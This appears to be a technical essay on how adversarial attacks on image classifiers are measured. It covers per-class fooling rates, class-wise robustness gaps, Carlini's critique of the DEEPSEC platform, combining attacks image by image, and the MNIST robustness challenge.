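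The plain mean of the ten class rates is also 30% here, because the weights are equal. Suppose instead that the network correctly classifies only 500 clean images of the tenth class, and the attack succeeds on 375 of them. The tenth class still has a rate of 75% and the plain mean is still 30%, but the overall rate falls to 2,625/9,500, or 27.6%. The worse a network does on clean images of a class, the less that class counts in the overall fooling rate. The error under attack counts every test image, so a class's weight does not depend on clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class, this error equals the plain mean of the class errors. MNIST's classes are only roughly equal in size, so the two differ slightly there.

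An overall fooling rate puts some limits on how much the per-class rates can differ. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) trained a small MNIST network to a clean accuracy of 98.63% and ran FGSM and PGD at seven epsilons, but reported only overall accuracies. At an epsilon of 0.3, PGD left 0.41% of the images correctly classified, or 41 of 10,000. Even if all 41 showed the same digit, the network's robust accuracy on that digit would be only about 4%, so accuracy can hardly differ between digits. At 0.05, FGSM left 95.03% correct. The 497 errors could be spread evenly across the digits, or they could make up about half the images of a single digit. At 0.1 there were 1,538 errors, enough for the network to misclassify every image of one digit and still be right on about 94% of the rest. Per-class rates are therefore most informative at small and moderate epsilons, before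 the attack succeeds on nearly every image.

### Easy to leave and easy to reach

A per-class fooling rate leaves out where the errors go. A source-to-target table keeps that information, with a row for each true class and a column for each label the network gives after the attack. If $n_{st}$ is the number of initially correct images of class $s$ that end up with label $t$, two different rates follow:

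$$F_s = \frac{\sum_{t \neq s} n_{st}}{A_s}, \qquad D_t = \frac{\sum_{s \neq t} n_{st}}{\sum_{s \neq t} A_s}.$$

$F_s$ is the per-class fooling rate, which measures how easily an attacker gets images out of class $s$. $D_t$ is the share of images from all other classes that the attacker gets into class $t$. A bank that reads amounts from cheques might worry most about other digits turning into nines, so it would need $D_9$ rather than $F_9$.

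In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot and colleagues (2015) made a table of this kind for a LeNet with convolutional layers of 20 and 50 filters, trained on MNIST. Their attack limits how many pixels change but not how much each one changes. At every step it computes how each output score depends on each pixel. It then picks two pixels that, if brightened together, would raise the target digit's score and lower the sum of the others, and turns both white. It stops when the network returns the target label or 14.5% of the 784 pixels have changed. They ran the attack on 10,000 test images, targeting each of the nine other digits in turn. Of these 90,000 runs, 97.05% succeeded, changing about 32 pixels on average.

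The failures were concentrated in particular digits. Images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to move to another label, while 1, 7 and 9 were easy. As targets, 1 and 7 were very hard to reach, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. Ranking the digits by per-class fooling rate would therefore put 1 near the top and 0 near the bottom, and ranking them by how often other digits are misclassified as them would roughly reverse the order.

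The attack probably explains part of the pattern because it only adds white. A 1 has few white pixels, so extra strokes can turn it into many other digits, while turning an 8 into a 1 would require removing strokes. Papernot and colleagues also ran a version that only darkens pixels, which succeeded in 64.7% of 9,000 runs, but they don't break that result down by digit. They attribute the pattern to the network classifying some digits more confidently than others. They found that the hard pairs needed more changes to leave the original label, but that the further changes needed to reach the target were similar for all pairs.

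Each cell in this table comes from a separate targeted attack, so a row is not quite a per-class fooling rate, and all nine of its cells could be 100%. In a table from one untargeted attack, each image is counted in exactly one column. An image counts as fooled in the untargeted sense if any of its nine targeted runs succeeds, so a row's average is a lower bound on the class's fooling rate under the nine runs combined.

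Because success rates near 100% hide differences, Papernot and colleagues also define the hardness of a pair as

$$H(s,t) = \int \varepsilon(s,t,\tau)\, d\tau,$$

where $\varepsilon(s,t,\tau)$ is the average share of pixels changed when the success rate is $\tau$. (This $\varepsilon$ is a measured average, not the attacker's limit.) They estimate the integral by running the attack at nine limits, from 0.3% to 38.3% of the pixels. One weakness is that the integral covers only the success rates that the attack reaches. A pair that stalls at 50% contributes half the range and can look easier than a pair that reaches 100% with fewer changes. With 97% success overall this rarely matters, but it would matter most for the hardest pairs.

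On CIFAR-10, *One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (2017) found that the number of successful attacks from class A to class B was usually close to the number from B to A. Cats and dogs were a vulnerable pair, and the classes whose images were easy to push into other classes were mostly also easy to push other images into. Whether the rate in one direction can be used to estimate the rate in the other therefore depends on the data set and the attack.

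*Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Pan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) measures a class's susceptibility by adding up the probabilities that images of the other classes will be misclassified as that class. The paper calls susceptible classes "more easily subverted", which can be misread as meaning that they have high per-class fooling rates. For Papernot and colleagues' LeNet, such a measure would single out 0 and 8, the digits whose own images were hardest to attack.

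A class can also have a low error rate because the network predicts that class often. A network that labels every image as a frog, for example, has a fooling rate of 0% on frogs. When Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) added random noise to CIFAR-10 images in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, accuracy was much higher on frogs than on any other class, and the network labelled many images of other classes as frogs.

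### How large the gaps between classes are

In *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021) measured the gap between the best and worst class on six data sets. For MNIST they used a four-layer convolutional network and 40 steps of PGD at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3. For CIFAR-10 they used ResNet-18, a much larger residual network, and 20 steps at an epsilon of 0.031. They trained each network once on clean images and once on adversarial ones.

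| Data set | Largest gap in clean accuracy, standard training | Largest gap in robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.98 points | 6.00 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 10.80 points | 52.80 points |

Overall robust accuracy on MNIST was above 95%, so even a 6-point gap means the worst digit's error under attack is well above average. On CIFAR-10, the gap is about as large as the overall robust accuracy of typical adversarially trained networks.

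The smallest of the four gaps, 0.98 points on MNIST, may be due to chance. If a network had a true accuracy of exactly 99% on every digit, each accuracy measured on 1,000 images would have a standard error of 0.31 points, and the best and worst of the ten would differ by about 1 point on average. The 0.98-point gap is therefore no evidence that the digits differ, and the sixfold increase to 6.00 points is measured from an unreliable baseline. The gaps under attack are too large to be explained by chance, which would produce a gap of about 2 points at 95% accuracy and about 5 points at 50%.

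The columns of the table also differ both in how the networks were trained and in whether the test images were clean or attacked. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports all four combinations of training and test images for a residual network on CIFAR-10, using PGD with an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The figures are error rates over all test images of a class.

| Training | Test images | Cat | Dog | Car | Ship | Cat minus car |
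|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 11.3% | 10.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 9.5 points |
| Standard | Attacked | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adversarial | Clean | 34.8% | 26.9% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 28.7 points |
| Adversarial | Attacked | 82.7% | 66.4% | 34.3% | 40.8% | 48.4 points |

The gap between cats and cars is 39 points larger in the last row than in the first. Adversarial training widens the gap by 19 points on clean images, and attacking the adversarially trained network adds the other 20. If the attack comes first, it removes the standard network's gap, because PGD succeeds on every image, and adversarial training then adds all 48 points of the final gap. Because the two changes interact, the amount attributed to training depends on the order.

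The gap in the second row is zero because of the epsilon. Benz and colleagues tested a network with 93.7% clean accuracy under an attack mild enough to leave 59.5% of the images correctly classified, and cats were the most vulnerable class. In another experiment, they found that the worst class's clean accuracy was about 9 points below the average after standard training and about 30 points below it after adversarial training. Under attack, the gap was slightly more than 30 points, so the change in training accounts for most of the gap in that experiment.

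The 82.7% for cats includes images that the network misclassified before the attack. Converting the last two rows of the table into fooling rates removes these clean errors. If every image that was initially wrong stayed wrong, the fooling rate is (82.7 − 34.8)/65.2, or 73%, for cats, 54% for dogs, 30% for cars and 37% for ships. The gap between cats and cars shrinks only from 48 to 43 points, so most of it comes from the attack. The overall fooling rate for these four classes would be 46.0%, lower than the 48.6% mean of the four rates, because the more vulnerable classes have fewer initially correct images.

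Xu and colleagues explain the effect of adversarial training with a model of two classes, in which the points of one class are more spread out. A one-dimensional example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. An easy class has its centre at −2 with a standard deviation of 1, and a hard class has its centre at +2 with a standard deviation of 2. A classifier assigns everything below a threshold to the easy class. The threshold with the fewest clean errors is −0.34, with error rates of 4.8% for the easy class and 12.1% for the hard one. An attacker who can move any point by 1 raises these to 25.5% and 25.1%, so the gap almost disappears.

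Adversarial training chooses the threshold that minimises the average error under this attack. The attack in effect moves each centre 1 closer to the other class. With the clusters closer together, the compact class is denser over more of the space between them, so the best threshold moves towards the spread-out class, to 0.24. Clean errors are now 1.3% for the easy class and 18.9% for the hard one, and errors under attack are 10.8% and 35.2%. The average error under attack falls from 25.3% to 23.0%, but the hard class's error rises. Xu and colleagues prove that the clean errors always shift in this direction in their model if epsilon is smaller than the distance from each centre to the midpoint. A deep network on CIFAR-10 is far more complicated, but its errors follow the same pattern as the example in all four combinations.

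### Picking the worst of ten noisy classes

Judging networks by their worst class can reverse a comparison based on the average. Benz and colleagues adjusted adversarial training so that each pass through the training data was followed by an increase in the loss weight of classes with below-average accuracy and a decrease for the others. Overall robust accuracy fell from 48.8% to 40.2%, but robust accuracy on cats, the worst class, rose by around 7 points.

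For a class of about 1,000 images, a fooling rate near 50% has a binomial interval of about ±3.1 points, and two such classes must differ by more than about 4.4 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the model initially classified only about 650 cat images correctly, so the interval for the cat class's 73% fooling rate is ±3.4 points.

Picking the highest of ten measured rates adds an upward bias that these intervals don't include. Suppose the true fooling rate is 50% in every class. Each rate measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points, and the highest of ten independent measurements is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate. The evaluator would therefore report a worst class at about 52.4%, even though all classes are equal. With 200 images per class, the bias is 5.4 points. The bias is doubled in the gap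 between the best and worst class, because the lowest measured rate is also too low. If one class is far worse than the rest, it has the highest measured rate in nearly every sample, and the bias is almost zero.

A held-out split removes the bias from the reported rate. The evaluator randomly divides each class's test images into two halves, picks the class with the highest fooling rate in the first half, and reports that class's rate in the second. Chance errors that raised the class's rate in the first half don't affect the second. The interval is wider, about 4.4 points either way with 500 images, but swapping the halves and averaging the two results recovers some of the lost precision. If the highest-rate class differs between the halves, the data are insufficient to identify the worst one. The procedure estimates the rate of the selected class, which may be slightly below that of the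 true worst class.

The problem grows with the number of classes. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the worst class on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it reports the average of the worst 10% of classes, partly because each class has only 100 test images. Averaging ten classes reduces the noise but leaves most of the bias. If all 100 classes had a true rate of 50%, the ten worst measured rates would still average between 58% and 59%.

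The same paper measures unevenness by dividing the standard deviation across classes by the average robust accuracy. Dividing by the error under attack instead can change which attack looks more uneven. Under PGD, one of the networks that Tian and colleagues tested had an overall robust accuracy of 52.1% and a standard deviation across classes of 15.0 points. Under a transfer attack, the figures were 80.2% and 7.5 points. Dividing by robust accuracy gives 0.29 for PGD and 0.09 for the transfer attack, so the classes look much more uneven under PGD. Dividing by the error gives 0.31 and 0.38, so they look more uneven under the transfer attack. Reporting all ten class rates avoids this ambiguity and takes one line of a table.

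### Whether the worst class stays the worst

There is strong evidence that cats are the most vulnerable class in CIFAR-10. Tian and colleagues trained large residual networks with four variants of adversarial training and ran five attacks on each, all at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.031. The attacks were FGSM, PGD, a transfer attack, a version of Carlini–Wagner (CW, which optimises a different loss) and NAttack (which only queries the network). Cats had the lowest robust accuracy in all twenty combinations, and cars had the highest.

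Some of the margins are tiny, however. Under the CW attack, for which Tian and colleagues used only 200 images per class, one network classified 77 cats and 78 birds correctly. In eleven of the twenty combinations, the difference between cats and the next class is within sampling error. The agreement between the combinations is more convincing than any single result, although they are not independent, since they share four networks and one test set. The class in second place varies; for the network with standard PGD training, it was dogs under FGSM and deer under PGD.

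The later paper *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) also names cats, along with deer, as the most vulnerable classes for ResNet-18 under 100 steps of PGD. *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025) reports average and worst-class accuracy side by side for PGD, a CW attack and AutoAttack (a fixed set of several attacks), so readers can see whether a defence helps the weakest class under each attack. The weakest class may differ between attacks, though, and readers need the class names to check this.

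The size of the gap depends much more on the attack. These are robust accuracies for the network that Tian and colleagues trained with standard PGD training:

| Attack | Overall | Cat | Car | Car minus cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 80.2% | 68.3% | 87.7% | 19.4 points |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 41.5% | 81.2% | 39.7 points |
| PGD | 52.1% | 25.3% | 71.6% | 46.3 points |

Replacing FGSM with PGD lowers robust accuracy by 13 points overall, with drops of 10 points for cars, 16 for cats and 17.5 for deer, the largest of any class. Tian and colleagues conclude that stronger attacks reduce accuracy more for vulnerable classes, and suggest that many images in these classes lie close to a decision boundary. Frogs and dogs are exceptions to this pattern. Accuracy falls by 16.5 points for frogs, which are more robust than the average class, but by only 10.8 for dogs, which are less robust.

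Tian and colleagues then built an attack aimed at images near a decision boundary. PGD can fail to find a useful direction when a network spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes. Their attack works like PGD, except that it enlarges the differences between the class scores before converting them into probabilities. On one of the four networks, overall robust accuracy was 60.7% under PGD and 50.4% under the new attack at the same epsilon. The drop was 24.9 points for deer, 16.9 for cats and 3.6 for horses, so PGD had overestimated robust accuracy on each of these classes by at least that much.

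None of these comparisons varies epsilon on a fixed network. When an attack succeeds on every image, as PGD did on Xu and colleagues' standard network at 8/255, no class does worse than another. At a very small epsilon, ranking the classes by error under attack gives nearly the same order as ranking them by clean error. Between these extremes, two classes can change places if one has many images near the boundary and the other has more at a moderate distance. Natural corruptions can also change the ranking. Benz and colleagues found that under most of them, such as frost or coarse pixels, dogs did worst instead of cats.

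On MNIST, there is less reason to expect the same digit to fare worst across networks. Benz and colleagues compared the clean per-class accuracies of two small networks, LeNet and ConvNet, and found a cosine similarity of 0.64. On CIFAR-10, the similarities between architectures were all above 0.93. Raw accuracies near 99% would give a similarity of almost exactly 1, so they must have compared deviations from the average, which makes the figure in effect a correlation. With only ten digits, a 95% interval for a correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.02 to 0.9. The order of the digits under attack could be more or less stable than their order by clean accuracy. The easy and hard digits in Papernot and colleagues' table come from a single network and an attack that only brightens pixels.

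### Errors of different severity

Fooling rates count all wrong labels equally, even when they are reported for every class. Mopuri and colleagues object that confusing two dog breeds is often harmless but misreading a stop sign is not, and they propose three measures that take into account the label predicted after the attack.

The first metric, FR@K, counts an attack as successful only if the original label is no longer among the network's top K labels. With K = 1, it is the label-flip rate. The second counts a changed label only if the two class names are far apart in meaning, according to a similarity score computed from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words. The third counts a changed label only if the two classes are visually dissimilar, as estimated by comparing the network's last-layer weights for the two classes.

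One study tested seven attacks on four large networks trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary, had a very high fooling rate but almost always swapped only the top two labels. In 10,000 images, it never pushed the original label below third place. The area under the curve of FR@K against K (maximum 1) was 0.02 for DeepFool on every network and between 0.68 and 0.83 for PGD. FGSM fooled the networks less often than some other attacks but caused more serious confusion than its fooling rate suggested.

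Part of this difference comes from when an attack stops. DeepFool stops as soon as it crosses a boundary, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss until its steps run out. A low FR@K under DeepFool therefore doesn't show that the network is safe from worse errors within the same epsilon. Another problem is that the visual measure relies on each network's own similarity scores. Mopuri and colleagues reply that the four networks largely agree, with an average variance of 0.0006 between their scores. But the corresponding standard deviation is about 0.024, which is not negligible compared with their threshold of 0.1. The measures can also disagree, as with ResNet-152, which had the least confusion in meaning of the four networks and the most visual confusion.

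WordNet is of little use for ten digits, but users can do a similar calculation with a source-to-target table, choosing their own weight for each type of error. Tian and colleagues list the labels that one adversarially trained network gave to the 1,000 cat images in the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Label given | Clean images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 710 | 262 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 |
| Another animal | 160 | 387 |
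| A vehicle | 42 | 97 |

The error under attack is 73.8%, and the fooling rate is about 63% if none of the initially wrong images became right. If only cats classified as vehicles count as errors, the error is 9.7% under attack and 4.2% on clean images. But the attack was untargeted, so its objective did not favor vehicles over dogs. An attack aimed at the four vehicle classes could well push more cats into them, so 9.7% is a lower bound on the worst-case error.

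## The DEEPSEC dispute over running and averaging attacks

Fooling rates from different papers are hard to compare because each research team uses its own networks, settings and code. Ling, Ji and colleagues built DEEPSEC, a software platform, to remove these differences and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. The project's page, *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and 13 defences, which are changes to a network, its training or its input meant to make attacks fail. Ling and colleagues computed adversarial examples on undefended MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, tested them on defended ones and concluded that all the defences were "more or less" effective.

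Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, called that conclusion false. Carlini, also the first author of *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, looked at DEEPSEC's code for four attacks and one defence and found at least one significant flaw in each. An unfinished draft of the critique, also online, gives some different figures.

### One FGSM attack, several success rates

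Ling and colleagues reported that FGSM with an epsilon of 0.3 made their small, undefended MNIST network misclassify 30.4% of images, a low rate for such a network. At the same epsilon, FGSM fooled Inkawhich's network on 86% of images. Comparing two different networks proves little, so Carlini attacked DEEPSEC's own trained network.

| Where the figure appears | FGSM code | Misclassified |
|---|---|---|
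| DEEPSEC paper | DEEPSEC | 30.4% |
| Carlini's draft | DEEPSEC, rerun | 38.3% |
| Carlini's draft | CleverHans | 61% |
| Carlini's final version | DEEPSEC, mean of 16 runs | 32.7% |
| Carlini's final version | Carlini's re-implementation | 66% |

Carlini's draft describes a check of the 61% figure. CleverHans did not support the software that DEEPSEC used, so Carlini copied the trained weights into a second program. The two versions gave every training and test image the same label with the same confidence. Carlini then computed the FGSM images with CleverHans and ran DEEPSEC's original network on them, and it also misclassified 61%. If the images were within the limit, the network's error at this epsilon is at least 61%, whatever caused DEEPSEC's lower figure. The final version gives 66% instead of 61%.

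The draft also treats the difference between 30.4% and 38.3% as statistically significant, but the final version's reruns don't support this. Over 16 runs of DEEPSEC's code, the success rate had a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points, so 38.3% is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean and 30.4% is 0.3 below it. The re-implementation's 66% is almost five standard deviations above the mean, too far for the variation between runs to explain.

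FGSM makes no random choices, so it is odd that the runs vary at all. Even if every run attacked a fresh random sample of 1,000 images, sampling would produce a standard deviation of only about 1.5 points. Something else in the code or set-up must have changed between runs, and the critique does not identify it. Ling and colleagues published no error bars. If their other attacks varied as much as FGSM did, a difference of less than about 19 points between two single runs could plausibly be due to chance.

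Carlini found similar shortfalls for other attacks. DEEPSEC's version of Papernot and colleagues' pixel-brightening attack succeeded on 76% of images, compared with 95% for the official version in CleverHans. At an epsilon of 0.3, DEEPSEC's PGD succeeded on 82.4% and its basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) on 75.6%, whereas earlier work had reported 100%. The evidence of a shortfall is weaker for PGD and the basic iterative method than for FGSM, because the 100% came from other networks.

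Readers could not have traced the faults from the published settings. According to Carlini's draft, the DEEPSEC paper gives an epsilon of 0.05 for a CIFAR-10 attack that takes a random step before FGSM, while the instructions that come with the code suggest 0.1. The paper also omits the number of steps for every iterative gradient attack.

### Attacks computed on a different network

The dispute concerned DEEPSEC's method as well as its faulty code. DEEPSEC generated each adversarial example on an undefended network and then tested it on the defended ones, so every score for a defence came from a transfer attack. *Attacks are not run on defenses in an all-pairs manner* (Carlini, 2019), a discussion on the project's code page, compares this to using existing malware to test a computer that stores its bytes in a new order. The malware would fail because it was written for the usual order, but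 anyone who knew the new order could attack the machine as easily as before.

A DEEPSEC author replied that the paper had stated at the start its assumption that the attacker knows the target network fully but is unaware of any defence. Ling and colleagues call this setting "non-adaptive and white-box". The author added that an adaptive attack, one designed for a particular defence, depends heavily on the attacker's skill, and that nobody can prove that a given adaptive attack is the best. In most cases, users could attack a defended network directly by loading its file in place of the undefended one.

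The point about skill is correct, and it is one reason why any measured fooling rate is only a lower bound. But it does not justify replaying attacks from another network, because an evaluator can run standard PGD, unmodified, on the defended network's gradients. That test would be non-adaptive and white-box in the usual sense, and Carlini regards it as the minimum for a white-box evaluation.

A transfer attack can miss many adversarial examples that a stronger attack would find. On one of Tian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was 28 points lower under white-box PGD than under a transfer attack. According to Carlini, most of the defences in DEEPSEC have a robust accuracy of 0% against the strongest known attacks.

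Apart from the coding errors, Carlini accepts DEEPSEC's tables as evidence about transfer, and he asked for the words "transfer-only" in the paper's abstract and conclusions. He reports that, before the DEEPSEC paper had been presented, a speaker at another security conference quoted it as evidence that existing defences work in the white-box setting.

The DEEPSEC team conceded more in a second discussion, *PGD adversarial training implementation is incorrect* (Carlini, 2019). Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial images, used a large network and ran 83 passes through the MNIST training data. DEEPSEC mixed in clean images, used a small network and stopped after 20 passes. It then ranked this version of the defence below a simpler form of adversarial training, contrary to earlier results.

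The DEEPSEC author called the mixing of clean and adversarial images careless and promised to fix it, but doubted that it had weakened the defence, since a clean image also lies within the permitted distance of itself. That is true, but PGD training works by lowering the loss on the worst image it can find within that distance, and every clean image in the mixture shifts some of the weight from the worst case to an easy one. Mądry joined the discussion and said his group had found that networks trained on such mixtures were less robust.

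The author argued that all defences should share the same network size and length of training, because tuning these separately for each defence could be unfair. Mądry agreed that a comparison with a fixed network and a fixed number of steps could be fair, provided that the evaluator retunes the remaining settings for those conditions. Settings chosen for a large network and a long training run may work poorly for a small network and a short run. Identical conditions can therefore still favour one defence over another, and a ranking obtained under them applies only to those conditions.

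### A denominator that depends on the attack

DEEPSEC's comparison of attacks had another problem, which would have remained even with perfect code. Its authors tested a defended network only on the images for which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended one. Write $S_A$ for the set of images on which attack $A$ succeeded there, $D$ for the defended network and $x_i^A$ for the altered version of image $i$. The share of successes against the defence is then

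$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S_A} \mathbf{1}\big[D(x_i^A) \neq y_i\big]}{|S_A|}.$$

The fooling rate also excludes some images, but it excludes the same ones for every attack on the network, whereas the set $S_A$ in DEEPSEC's formula changes with the attack.

*Comparing attack effectiveness is done incorrectly* (Carlini, 2019) illustrates the consequence with two targeted attacks on CIFAR-10. The least-likely-class attack (LLC) takes a single step towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Its iterative version (ILLC) takes many small steps and is much stronger. Yet DEEPSEC's average accuracy over all defences is 39.4% under LLC and 58.7% under ILLC, which makes LLC look like the stronger attack. According to Carlini's draft, LLC also produced the lower accuracy on every defended network but one, often by more than 20 percentage points.

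The numbers for the network that used DEEPSEC's version of PGD training show what went wrong in one of these comparisons. The counts of mislabelled images are calculated from the published accuracies.

| | LLC | ILLC |
|---|---|---|
| Successes on the undefended network, of 1,000 | 134 | 1,000 |
| Accuracy of the defended network on those images | 61.2% | 83.7% |
| Images the defended network mislabelled | 52 | 163 |
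| Share of the tested images | 38.8% | 16.3% |

ILLC made the defended network mislabel three times as many images, but its rate is less than half as high because its denominator is more than seven times as large. The 134 images misclassified after a single step are also unlikely to be typical. Many of them were probably close to a decision boundary, which would make them easy to attack on the defended network too.

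These results don't show which attack is stronger against the defended network. Ling and colleagues didn't report how that network classified the other 866 LLC images, so its error rate on all 1,000 could be anywhere from 5.2%, if it got all 866 right, to 91.8%, if it got them all wrong. Images that failed to fool the undefended network may still fool the defended one, because the two have different decision boundaries. A valid comparison would test both attacks on all 1,000 images, or at least on the same 134.

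### Why a mean over attacks does not measure security

DEEPSEC summarised each defence by its average accuracy over the attacks. Carlini objects in *Paper uses averages instead of the minimum for security analysis* (2019) that security analysis differs from other tests of reliability because it concerns the worst case. An average weighted by how often each ordinary fault occurs predicts how often a system will fail, but an attacker chooses the method that works.

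Suppose three attacks have fooling rates of 0%, 0% and 90% on one network, and 40% each on another. The first network has the lower mean, 30% against 40%, but an attacker who tries all three fools it on 90% of the images. DEEPSEC's averages for CIFAR-10 are misleading in a similar way. The paper highlights the simpler form of adversarial training as the defence with the best average, but Carlini cites attacks that reduce its accuracy below that of Mądry and colleagues' method in every norm tested.

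Some of DEEPSEC's averages also mix norms. Carlini explains that a robustness of 60% would then mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random (50% L-infinity, 45% L2 and 5% L0, which counts the changed pixels) and then a random attack designed for that norm. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. The average also includes attacks that some defences were never meant to resist, since Mądry and colleagues designed their CIFAR-10 defence only for L-infinity perturbations of up to about 0.031.

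Some of the attacks, such as the L2 version of Carlini–Wagner, are minimum-norm attacks, which have no epsilon. Carlini points out in his draft that such an attack should always succeed eventually, if only by turning the picture into one of another class. The informative result is the distance it needed, which a success rate doesn't measure.

Reporting the best single attack's result instead of the mean would remove most of these problems, but it can still understate the number of images on which at least one attack succeeds. In an invented example, a network initially classifies ten images correctly, and three attacks under the same threat model each fool it on four of them.

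| Attack | Images fooled | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 40% |
| C | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 40% |
| At least one of the three | 1 to 8 | 80% |

The mean fooling rate is 40%, and the best single attack also reaches 40%, but together the attacks fool the classifier on eight of the ten images. The combined fooling rate, the share of initially correct images that at least one attack fools, is therefore 80%.

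In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks image by image. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack. If $x_i^{(j)}$ is the version of image $i$ that attack $j$ produces, the robust accuracy under this rule is

$$R_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_j \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i^{(j)}) = y_i\big] \;\le\; \min_j \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(x_i^{(j)}) = y_i\big].$$

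The right-hand side is the robust accuracy under the single attack that works best over the whole test set. The left-hand side uses the best attack for each image. In the example, the left side is 20% and the right side is 60%. The combined fooling rate is one minus the left side, computed only on images the model initially classifies correctly.

The separate rates $F_j$ of several attacks do not determine the combined rate. They only limit it to the range

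$$\max_j F_j \;\le\; F_{\text{combined}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_j F_j\Big).$$

Three attacks that each succeed on four of ten images could all fool the classifier on the same four, for a combined rate of 40%, or together fool it on all ten. If their successes were independent, the expected combined rate would be $1 - 0.6^3$, or 78%. Real attacks probably overlap more than that, since an image near a decision boundary is an easy target for all of them. Computing the actual rate requires each attack's result on every image, but most published tables give only totals.

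Adding a weak attack can lower the mean while raising the combined rate. Suppose attack D fools the network only on image 9. The mean over the four attacks falls to 32.5%, which makes the network seem safer, while the combined rate rises to 90%. Adding an attack can never lower the combined rate. Like a single attack's rate, the combined rate is a lower bound on the worst case if all the attacks obey the same limit. However, if a network's predictions are partly random, running many attacks will eventually produce chance errors on many images.

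In one of DEEPSEC's tables, an MNIST attacker succeeds less often with a limit of 0.6, which is large enough to turn any image grey, than with 0.2. Carlini's draft attributes this kind of reversal to the use of FGSM. Applying the same rule, by counting successes found at 0.2 as successes at 0.6, would have removed the reversal.

A May 2026 study of attacks on language models found a similar gap between the best single configuration and the union of all configurations.

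### The same attack in different libraries

AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà, Rony and colleagues, tests implementations on a much larger scale than Carlini did, comparing 102 attacks on nine networks. Earlier comparisons used different networks and measured either the success rate at one epsilon, such as 8/255, or the median perturbation needed to fool the network. Neither measure shows how an attack performs at other epsilons, so Cinà and colleagues compare whole curves of robust accuracy against epsilon.

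An attack's curve follows from the smallest perturbation with which it causes an error on each image. Cinà and colleagues also draw a best known curve, using the smallest perturbation that any of the attacks found for each image. This applies Carlini and colleagues' image-by-image rule at every epsilon at once. The optimality score measures how close an attack's own curve comes to the best known curve. It is 100% if the two match everywhere and falls as the area between them grows.

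That area has a simple meaning. If $d_i$ is the distance that an attack needs for image $i$ (zero if the network is wrong from the start), then up to any largest epsilon $m$,

$$\int_0^m R_A(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min(d_i, m).$$

The area between the curves is therefore the average amount by which the attack's perturbations exceed the smallest known ones, with all distances capped at $m$. For example, if an attack matches the smallest known perturbation on nine of ten images but needs 0.12 on the tenth, where the smallest is 0.08, the area is 0.04/10, or 0.004.

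The best known curve comes from attacks, so it is only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. If all 102 attacks miss the same adversarial example, none of them loses points for it. A stronger attack added later could lower the scores of all the others, even if their results stayed the same.

One attack scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one library and 26% in another. Someone who ran the weaker version would have found much larger perturbations than necessary, and might have concluded that the network was more robust than it was. Evaluators should therefore report the library and its version along with the attack's name. They can check for a weak implementation by running a second library on the same weights, as Carlini did with DEEPSEC's network, and can add any new successes to the combined rate.

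The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* offers a shared reference implementation as protection against this problem, and even claims that high accuracy on a benchmark run with the library corresponds to a robust network. A good library can ensure that an attack works as its inventors intended, but a correctly implemented attack can still be weak. On DEEPSEC's MNIST network, Carlini's corrected FGSM succeeded on 66% of images at an epsilon of 0.3, while DEEPSEC's own PGD, which Carlini considered faulty, reached 82.4%.

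## One robust digit classifier under eighteen attacks

The effect of an attack's strength is easiest to see when nothing else varies, as in the MNIST challenge, a public contest run by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017). They trained one small convolutional network, published its design and training code, and invited anyone to attack it. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with every pixel within 0.3 of its original value on the 0-to-1 scale. The organisers themselves checked the limit and ran the network on the images, so a bug in an entrant's code could weaken an attack but not inflate its score.

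The organisers kept the weights secret until October 2017, which restricted entrants to transfer attacks. They then released the weights and opened a second leaderboard for white-box attacks, which had eighteen entries when the contest closed in May 2022. All eighteen used the same weights, images and epsilon, so the differences between them are exact counts on this test set, with no sampling error.

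### Training against PGD

The network has two convolutional layers, with 32 and 64 filters, and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. With ordinary training, a network of this design labels 99.2% of clean images correctly, but only 6.4% of FGSM images at an epsilon of 0.3. Mądry and colleagues instead chose the weights to solve

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 0.3} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

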